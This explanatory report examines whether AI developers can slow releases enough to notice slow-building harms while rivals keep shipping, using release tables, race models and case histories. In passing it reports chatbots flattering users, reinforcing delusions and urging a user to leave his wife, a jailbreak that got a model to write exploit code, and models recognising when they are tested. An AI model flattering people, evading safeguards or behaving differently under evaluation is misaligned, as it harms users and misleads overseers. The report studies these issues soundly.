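# Can AI developers slow their releases enough to notice harm while rivals keep shipping?

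## How do release intervals compare with the time it takes to notice harm?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A developer trains a model on large amounts of text, tests it, and then offers it to customers in an app or through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. Within months, and lately within weeks, the developer offers a newer model and begins to withdraw the older one.

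Testing before release catches some of the harm a model can do, but the rest shows up only once people use it. Some harms take a long time to notice, because they build up over months of use or because nobody connects them with the model at first. If noticing them takes longer than the interval between releases, the next model comes out before anyone knows what was wrong with the last one. A developer could release less often or watch each model for longer before releasing the next, but its rivals don't have to do the same, and its customers can leave.

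The size of the problem depends on the release interval and the detection lag. The *release interval* is the time between a developer's consecutive general releases, where a *general release* makes a model available to any customer or member of the public. The *detection lag* is the time from a model's release until someone recognises a harm it causes and identifies the model as the cause.

### The pace of release

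The table below counts one general release per version number, dated to the day any customer could first use a language model with that number. It excludes models for voice, images or robotics, and models that only approved organisations can use. Google labels many of its early versions "experimental" or "preview", but they count if any customer could use them.

| OpenAI | Days since last | Anthropic | Days since last | Google | Days since last |
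|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, 31 Jan 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 | – |
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | 27 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 238 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 Apr 2025 | 46 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 129 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| o4-mini, 16 Apr 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May 2026 | 89 |
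| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 21 Jul 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-5.1, 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug 2026 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 Sep 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 Sep 2026 | 21 | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct 2026 | 41 |
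| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 48 | | |
| GPT-5.5, 24 Apr 2026 | 50 | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 76 | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 Sep 2026 | 26 | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 49 | | | | |
| **Median interval** | **49** | | **51.5** | | **63** |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from the company's API *Changelog*. The date for GPT-5.3-Codex is from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the date for GPT-6.2 is from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, which begin in August 2025, except the date for Fable 5.2, which is from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The Gemini dates up to version 3.1 come from Google's API changelog, and those for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash from Google's *Release Notes* for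 the Gemini app. The last three dates come from Google Cloud, the technology site tbreak and a later Google changelog entry.

Each company releases a new numbered version every seven to nine weeks, though the interval depends on which releases are counted. If only the models at the top of each company's general range count, the median rises to 75 days for OpenAI and 62.5 for Anthropic. Counting every model and update would shorten it. Anthropic released three models numbered 5.5 within 15 days, and OpenAI changed the model behind its "chat-latest" label, which tracks the one in ChatGPT, four times between late May and early October 2026 without giving it a new number.

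Google has clearly sped up, from a gap of 238 days between releases in 2025 to gaps of three to six weeks since late July 2026. OpenAI's trend is less clear. Its two longest gaps and its shortest all fall in 2025, and its median gap for 2026 is 50 days.

### How long harms take to surface

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year. The company described the update as a subtle change that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Four days later OpenAI reversed it because the model had become overly agreeable, or sycophantic. That detection lag is about as short as one could hope for, probably because the fault was visible in single replies and many people saw them at once. In June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, after automated monitoring detected a rise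 in the number of conversations flagged for their content.

Quick detection did not get rid of sycophancy. According to Releasebot's copy of OpenAI's notices, on 29 October 2026 the company was again adjusting a model to be less flattering, this time GPT-6 for users on its free and cheapest plans. Mild sycophancy can persist or return even though blatant cases get noticed in days.

Even a plain error in a widely used product can last for weeks. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spends reasoning before it answers. By mistake, it also shortened the reasoning time for the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. The error may not have harmed anyone.

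Harm from prolonged use takes longer to notice. When someone grows isolated, or a chatbot reinforces their delusions over many weeks, there is no single bad reply for a tester to flag. OpenAI responded to such cases in October 2025. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to better recognise signs of mental and emotional distress, with guidance from mental health experts. On 27 October it revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

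GPT-4o had been on general release since 13 May 2024, more than 17 months (532 days) before that revision. This is an upper limit on the detection lag, because the October dates mark when OpenAI changed its rules, and it had recognised the harm earlier. Nothing in the notices ties the harm to GPT-4o alone. Even half of that period, 266 days, is longer than any interval in the table.

### Why the order matters

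Suppose a developer releases a model every *I* days. A harm takes *L* days to recognise and trace, and the developer then needs *F* days to build the lesson into a new model. The next model can include the lesson only if *L* + *F* is less than *I*. Otherwise, the developer releases roughly (*L* + *F*) / *I* models without it.

For the sycophantic update, *L* was four days, and OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the previous version, so no successor was involved. For harm from prolonged use, OpenAI released models under six new version numbers (o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4 and GPT-5) between GPT-4o's release and the October 2025 revision. At its current median interval of 49 days, it would release models under ten new version numbers in the same period.

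Developers who notice harm late may have released several more models without fixing it, and they may not be able to fix it by restoring the previous version. That works only if the previous version is sound, and after a year of undetected harm several earlier versions may share the fault. The harm also becomes harder to trace. Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT six times under the same name, and it conceded in the first of those notices that it could not yet describe exactly how the responses had changed. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with a newer model. A person months into a relationship with a chatbot may therefore have talked to several models, and a doctor or researcher has little evidence for working out which one caused the harm.

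Frequent releases also deliver repairs quickly for harms that someone has already recognised. This is less persuasive as an argument for short intervals, because the repairs of April, June and October 2025 all changed existing models or the rules for them. A developer could keep making such repairs while leaving more time between new models.

### What a developer can delay

An *observation period* is time spent testing or watching a model before the next step. What it can reveal depends on who is using the model during that time. A developer can pause at five points.

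A developer can delay training, in which case there is no new model to observe. It can delay *internal use*, which is its own use of an unreleased model, including for AI research. This may prevent accidents inside the company, but the developer learns nothing about customers from the wait. It can delay *limited release*, which gives selected users a model before or instead of general release, or it can delay general release itself. It can also delay replacement by keeping the current model in service after a newer one exists.

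*Pacing*, a term that came into use in 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. It mostly concerns training and internal use, as did many of the delays that developers announced that year, so a company can practise pacing and still release on its usual schedule.

Anthropic's releases in the spring and summer of 2026 show how much the choice matters. In early April, the company gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes its distribution as strictly limited. Ordinary customers got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a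 weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The hold on Mythos gave Anthropic about two months to watch selected organisations use it. That helps the company learn how a model affects software security, but it could learn very little about the effects on lonely teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, since they had no access. The hold also didn't lengthen Anthropic's release interval, because the company released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Opus 4.8 had been the best Claude model open to everyone for just 12 days when Fable 5 overtook it.

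Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its launch and restored it on 1 July. Fable 5.1's general release followed on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5's. The public could use Fable 5 on about 65 of those days, and there were no users to observe during the suspension.

If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.1 instead, it would have had more time to see how the public used Fable 5 before deciding what to release next. Delaying a general release lets a developer learn more about the model already in use, provided people keep using it, but doesn't show how the public will use the delayed model.

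Developers can keep gaining that experience after releasing a successor if they delay replacing the older model, but how long they wait varies widely. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 21 months, but GPT-5.1 for only 118 days. Google replaces models even sooner. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October, 56 days later, was sending all API requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon, which it called its most capable model in October, on 15 December, after 63 days, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. It shut down Gemini 3 Pro after 111 days, while the model was still labelled "preview".

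For slow harms, a model's retirement date can matter more than its successor's release date, because a company that wants to know how a year of using one model affects people has to keep that model available for a year.

### Three claims about waiting

Disagreement over slower releases is largely about three claims. One is that a developer can slow its releases even if its rivals don't. This is most plausible for a company with a long *lead*, meaning the time a rival would need to match its best model. A developer with a six-month lead could add two months to its release interval and still have the best product on the market, but one with a three-week lead could not.

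Critics answer that waiting only moves users elsewhere. Whether it does depends on the *diversion share*, the fraction of a developer's usage that moves to rivals when it delays a release. If the share is close to zero, people keep using an older model whose faults are better known, but if it is high, the developer loses revenue and the users it meant to observe, who may end up with a product that had less safety testing.

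The remaining claim is that a common rule would solve the problem, since no developer could gain by skipping the wait. The rule might be a *minimum observation period*, which an agreement or a law forbids developers to shorten. A weaker version is a *conditional commitment*, a promise to wait only if named rivals wait too. Either would have to specify which of the five steps it delays, and for how long. Ninety days of public use before replacement would be ample time to notice a fault like the one in April 2025. That is longer than the median release interval at each of the three companies, but only about a sixth of the 17 months between GPT-4o's release and OpenAI's new rules on delusion and emotional reliance.

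## Why does a developer lose by waiting when its rivals do not?

Suppose two developers of about equal standing each have a new model ready. Each can release it to the public now or spend three more months watching how people use its current one, and neither knows what the other will do. The invented payoffs below cover everything a developer cares about over the following year, including revenue, reputation and the cost of dealing with failures. Each number is the developer's own payoff, and the rival faces the same table.

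| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10 | 4 |
| Developer ships | 12 | 6 |

If the rival waits, the developer earns 10 by waiting and 12 by shipping, because shipping wins customers who want the newer model. If the rival ships, the developer earns 6 by shipping and 4 by waiting, because those customers leave if it waits. Shipping earns more in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both ship and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer may believe that everyone would gain if the whole industry waited, but it would still lose by waiting alone.

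*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see slowing down as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Martin was discussing the pace of development rather than release dates, but the incentive is similar. He adds that both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for slower development.

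### When waiting becomes stable

The dilemma depends on the lone shipper earning more by shipping than by waiting. If hurried releases failed in public often enough that customers punished them, the lone shipper's payoff could drop from, say, 12 to 9.

| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10 | 4 |
| Developer ships | 9 | 6 |

Now a developer does better by waiting if it expects its rival to wait, but it should still ship if it expects the rival to ship. Both developers waiting and both shipping are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and shipping is worth 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*), so waiting is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to wait or ship should therefore ship.

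Customers can only punish failures they know about. They noticed the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days, so a developer could plausibly lose business over a fault of that kind. If it takes a year to trace a harm to a model, the lone shipper's payoff for that year stays close to 12. Market pressure is therefore weakest for slow harms, which most need a long observation period.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a game that unfolds over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. The paper's main focus is equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk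 is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the second table, and at high risk, only pacing is.

According to their formulas, two firms that start level with safety research do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if the effective hazard, roughly the yearly rate of disaster, is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *α* − *β* is the growth rate of profits when both firms race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the threshold is 5% a year.

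Few product harms would come near that, and most would not also end a rival's profits. The game also models the speed of development, so it applies more directly to training than to the date of a general release.

Expectations about rivals also seem to matter to people in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

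Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. In the main analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind than when ahead, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and the participants weren't running companies.

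### How long to wait for an unseen rival

A developer chooses how long to wait before shipping, often without knowing how close its rivals are. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) models this problem for scientists. Its example is Charles Darwin, who wanted to publish a complete account of natural selection but settled for a short sketch once he learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached similar conclusions.

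In the model, two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random time, and neither can see whether the other has had one. After her breakthrough, each researcher decides how long to develop the idea before publishing. The payoff from publishing first, *L*(*m*), rises with the waiting time *m* up to an optimal length and then falls. Whoever publishes second gets nothing.

Waiting slightly longer raises the payoff at the rate *L*′(*m*)/*L*(*m*), but it also risks losing everything to the other researcher. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate *λ*, each researcher publishes when *L*′(*m*)/*L*(*m*) equals *λ*. In the authors' main example this gives

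*m* = (1/*μ*) ln[(*λ* + *r*) / (*λ* + *r* − *μ*)],

where *μ* is the rate at which the work gains value and *r* is the rate at which the researcher discounts the future. With *μ* at 5% a year and *r* at 10%, a researcher with no rival waits 13.86 years. If each researcher has a breakthrough after one year on average, the wait falls to 0.93 years, and each can expect only 9.1% of what she would have earned alone. Even a slow rival makes a large difference: with one breakthrough per decade on average, the formula gives 5.75 years.

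For an AI developer, the breakthrough is a finished model and the wait is an observation period before general release. Anything that helps rivals finish models sooner shortens the wait. Better tools for improving a finished model lengthen it, because each extra week of waiting then adds more value.

Differences in ability also affect how long researchers wait. When one researcher has breakthroughs more often than her rival, she lets her ideas mature longer because the rival is less of a threat. The slower researcher hurries, and does worse work as the gap between them widens. If AI developers behave similarly, the companies trying to catch up will watch least carefully for harm.

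Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. It assumes that a researcher who is late loses everything, but the second developer to release a comparable AI system still sells it, and so loses much less. Each researcher in the model also moves only once, whereas developers release systems repeatedly. They can respond to what a rival did last time and repair a product after its release.

Those differences give a developer more room to wait than the researcher in the example has, but another difference gives it less. A researcher who waits benefits from the better paper, while much of the benefit of a developer's waiting goes to users who avoid harm. If the developer would never have had to pay for that harm, it has little reason to consider it when deciding whether to wait.

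### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI and examines what happens as *n* grows. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team that takes more care lowers its chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

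How much care a team takes depends partly on its enmity, *e*, toward its rivals. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
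| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, adding teams raises the danger in every row. It does not do so when teams know only their own capability and differences in capability matter much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make a team less cautious. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has to guard against taking risks in a race it would have won without them. When every team's capability is public, the leading team knows its exact margin and can reduce its precautions to the level that just keeps it in front.

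Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons the slower pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond to a rival's choice, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms react to each other continuously.

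AI developers compete repeatedly, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point. Their general releases are public, but the models they use internally often aren't, so a developer might see that a rival has delayed a release without knowing whether the rival has also slowed its training.

The older model also has a single finish line, and the winner takes the whole prize. This poorly describes seven-week product cycles in which several companies sell similar models at once, though it might describe a race to the first system of overwhelming power.

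### What a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of one, so a team with no lead takes no precautions. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would double that level.

Suppose a developer releases a model that its rival will need two months to match, and that some harm from the model will take six months to recognise and trace. To learn about that harm before releasing a successor, the developer has to wait six months. Its rival catches up after two, so for the remaining four the developer sells a model no better than its rival's, and probably a worse one, because the rival will keep improving.

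A two-month lead is roughly the time between releases at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It would cover the week or less that OpenAI took to notice the faults it reversed in April and June 2025, but very little of the time that harm from prolonged use takes to appear.

A developer that delays only the general release can keep training in the meantime. It may lose customers while keeping its technical lead, and it can release a stronger model when the wait ends. If it also pauses training, it gives up that lead and starts its next observation period from a weaker position. The four-month delay therefore hurts the developer less when it applies only to release, although how much less depends on how many customers leave and whether they come back.

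### Evidence from structural biology

Nobody has compared AI companies with similar developers that had no rivals to measure how much rivalry shortens observation periods. The closest good evidence comes from science. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive records when scientists collected their data and when they deposited the finished structure. It also scores how well each structure fits the experimental evidence, a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the protein's importance.

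Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using facts known before the project was finished, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this predicted importance with projects at the 10th. The more important structures were about 60% more likely to have two teams racing for them. Projects typically took 1.8 years, but scientists completed the more important structures about two and a half months faster than the less important ones, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

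Hill and Stein considered whether important proteins might be harder to work on. Controlling for molecule size barely changed the results, and the quality gap remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist. They also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose scientists aim to map many proteins and care less about publishing first. These groups spent slightly longer on important structures. Using them as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimated that competition made other scientists finish important structures more than four months faster and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

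An experiment supports the causal claim. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told a randomly chosen group that another team was probably working on it. That group expected to finish in 11 months, while people who thought they had no competitor expected to take 17. The group also planned slightly fewer quality checks. The survey drew only 309 complete responses from just over 3,000 invitations, but a larger version covering other fields found that competition shortened projects in all of them.

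These effects are much smaller than the fall from 13.86 years to 0.93 in the worked example. One reason may be that scientists who finish second still get some credit, just as AI developers who release second still get customers. The comparison also differs from the one in the example, because even the less important proteins had some competition. On this evidence, rivalry might shorten a developer's observation period by a fifth or a third.

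Later work recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment at an estimated $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. AI developers can often repair a model far more cheaply. Unlike a protein structure, though, a model has users who may be harmed before it is repaired, and the repair doesn't undo that harm.

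### Signs of pressure at AI companies

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless. The new model was o3, and sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

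Eight sources are more persuasive than one, but readers can't check who they were or which tests they saw. The comparison with GPT-4 also sets a high baseline, since six months was a long time even before releases reached their current pace.

More than a year later, the complaint had spread beyond one company. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers, again unnamed, were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, described a different cause on the record. He said companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, and this dependence is part of why testing windows are short. If Chan is right, less competition would not by itself give testers more time.

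OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that safety staff had felt pressured to finish their tests in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The dates are public record, but the family would have to prove the company's motive and the length of the original testing plan.

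OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, about four weeks after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In early December several news organisations reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it. An OpenAI executive denied that the code red had determined the release date. Wanting time to improve the model isn't necessarily the same as wanting more safety tests, so the episode is better evidence of pressure on the release date than of reduced testing.

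OpenAI responded to the April 2025 report by saying that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models, according to City AM. This is somewhat persuasive, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. A week of automated testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month of manual work did in 2023, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was.

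However, speed alone does not explain why a developer would stop sooner. In the model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, people who learn more from each week of work have a reason to spend longer on it. A developer that uses automation to finish the same checks sooner, and then releases at once, spends none of the time it saved on further checks.

Outside evaluators may not benefit from automation. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers and soon hit limits on its use, while larger tests consume more and more expensive computing power. Chan also warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so running more tests may not better show how they behave with customers. Faster tests also do little to reveal harms that build up over months of use.

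## What happened when developers held back on their own?

Some developers have waited despite this pressure, without any promise that their rivals would wait too. Before 2026, they mostly withheld finished models from the public. Anthropic did the same for about four months in 2026. But the other delays that year affected training or internal use, and the companies kept releasing models throughout.

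### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the complete model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

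OpenAI spent much of that time looking for harm. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version about a quarter of its size. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But in November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because spammers have no reason to reveal which tools they use, and for most of the period the public had only the weaker versions.

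In August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own copy of the full GPT-2 model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it 75 days before OpenAI published the original. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so the delay cost it little revenue, but some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract attention.

### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept back

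Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, on 18 May 2021. Employees could use it, and in August 2022 the company began letting some of the public try a restricted version. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public on 30 November 2022. The following month Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google nevertheless announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and dropped Bard's waiting list on 10 May, almost two years after announcing LaMDA.

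Google lost its head start and some of its staff by delaying. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot. They founded Character.AI, which released its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and bring the two men back.

Internal use of LaMDA gave an early hint of harm. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing the model for hateful language, became convinced that it was sentient and said so publicly in June 2022. Google fired him. One person's reaction isn't much evidence, but it suggested that long conversations with a chatbot could lead people to form intense beliefs about it. OpenAI wrote rules on delusion and emotional reliance three years later.

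Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. On 14 March 2023, it began giving customers access by application. The company said it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would do less to speed up the race. The delay gave Anthropic about a year for research, but during that time it couldn't observe Claude's effects on the public. By one estimate, ChatGPT had reached 100 million users before Claude's release.

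### GPT-4's six months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it to paying ChatGPT customers on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for half a year before releasing it. It risked little by waiting, because no rival had a comparable model on sale. In the middle of the testing period, it also gave the public something new by releasing ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model. Anthropic similarly gave the public something new while it tested Mythos in 2026.

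Some people used GPT-4 before the testing was over. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft began offering people on a waiting list a Bing search chatbot that ran on an early version of the model. Nine days later the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, explaining that very long ones could confuse the model.

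Microsoft had adapted the model for its own product, so OpenAI's testers weren't solely to blame. But ten days of limited release exposed a fault that months of expert testing had either missed or failed to fix. The fault appeared in long conversations, which testers have less time for than users do.

### Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos

Anthropic began holding Mythos back about two months before its limited release in April. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company first had models of this class in February. Fable 5's general release came four months later, in June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. During those four months, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash.

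Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic, so he had reason to emphasise the sacrifice, and he gave no estimate of lost revenue. A lead of that length has some support in one skill, exploiting software flaws. In October, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, it said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at this skill. American rivals may have been closer.

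Outsiders also can't tell how freely Anthropic chose to hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he argues, circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

The extra time let Anthropic build safeguards, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reported on launch day. But three days later, US government export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

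Anthropic restored both models with a new filter after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic said the filter blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The company maintained that the jailbreak had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models.

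Four months of waiting did not prevent this, probably because the fault was in the safeguards, which Anthropic had spent those months building. The organisations that used Mythos Preview in April had little chance to test the unfinished safeguards. Another observation period, with the safeguards in place and outsiders trying to break them, might have caught the problem before general release.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

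On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The pause covered OpenAI's newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the two weeks ended.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave two reasons for the pause. The first was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The second was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. During the pause, the company strengthened the barriers around its research systems and monitored more of its training.

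OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no overall figure. Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, a cost the company won't pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Experts estimated that investigating the incident had used computing worth $4 million to $15 million, not including the cost of the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

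Product work and releases continued. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after disclosing the pause and 27 days after the early evidence about the model's hacking ability. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company was still changing test scores in the announcement after publishing it, which suggests that it prepared the launch in a hurry. Astra came 56 days after OpenAI's previous numbered release, a week longer than the company's median gap. The pause may have delayed Astra's release by up to two weeks, but customers saw nothing unusual.

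Internal use may even have grown while training was restricted. According to OpenAI's figures, its typical researcher's use of AI agents rose steeply in late July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that staff got access to Astra then. A pause in training doesn't stop a company's employees from using the model it has already trained.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web, and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Google released two new versions of Gemini Flash between mid-August and 2 September. Anthropic also gave outsiders less chance to look for problems by leaving Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

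The pause did not uncover the incident that led to it. The evidence about Astra's hacking ability emerged during those weeks, but it came from testing the model, and the company might have found it without pausing. Neither the incident nor the evidence concerned harm to customers, who didn't yet have Astra.

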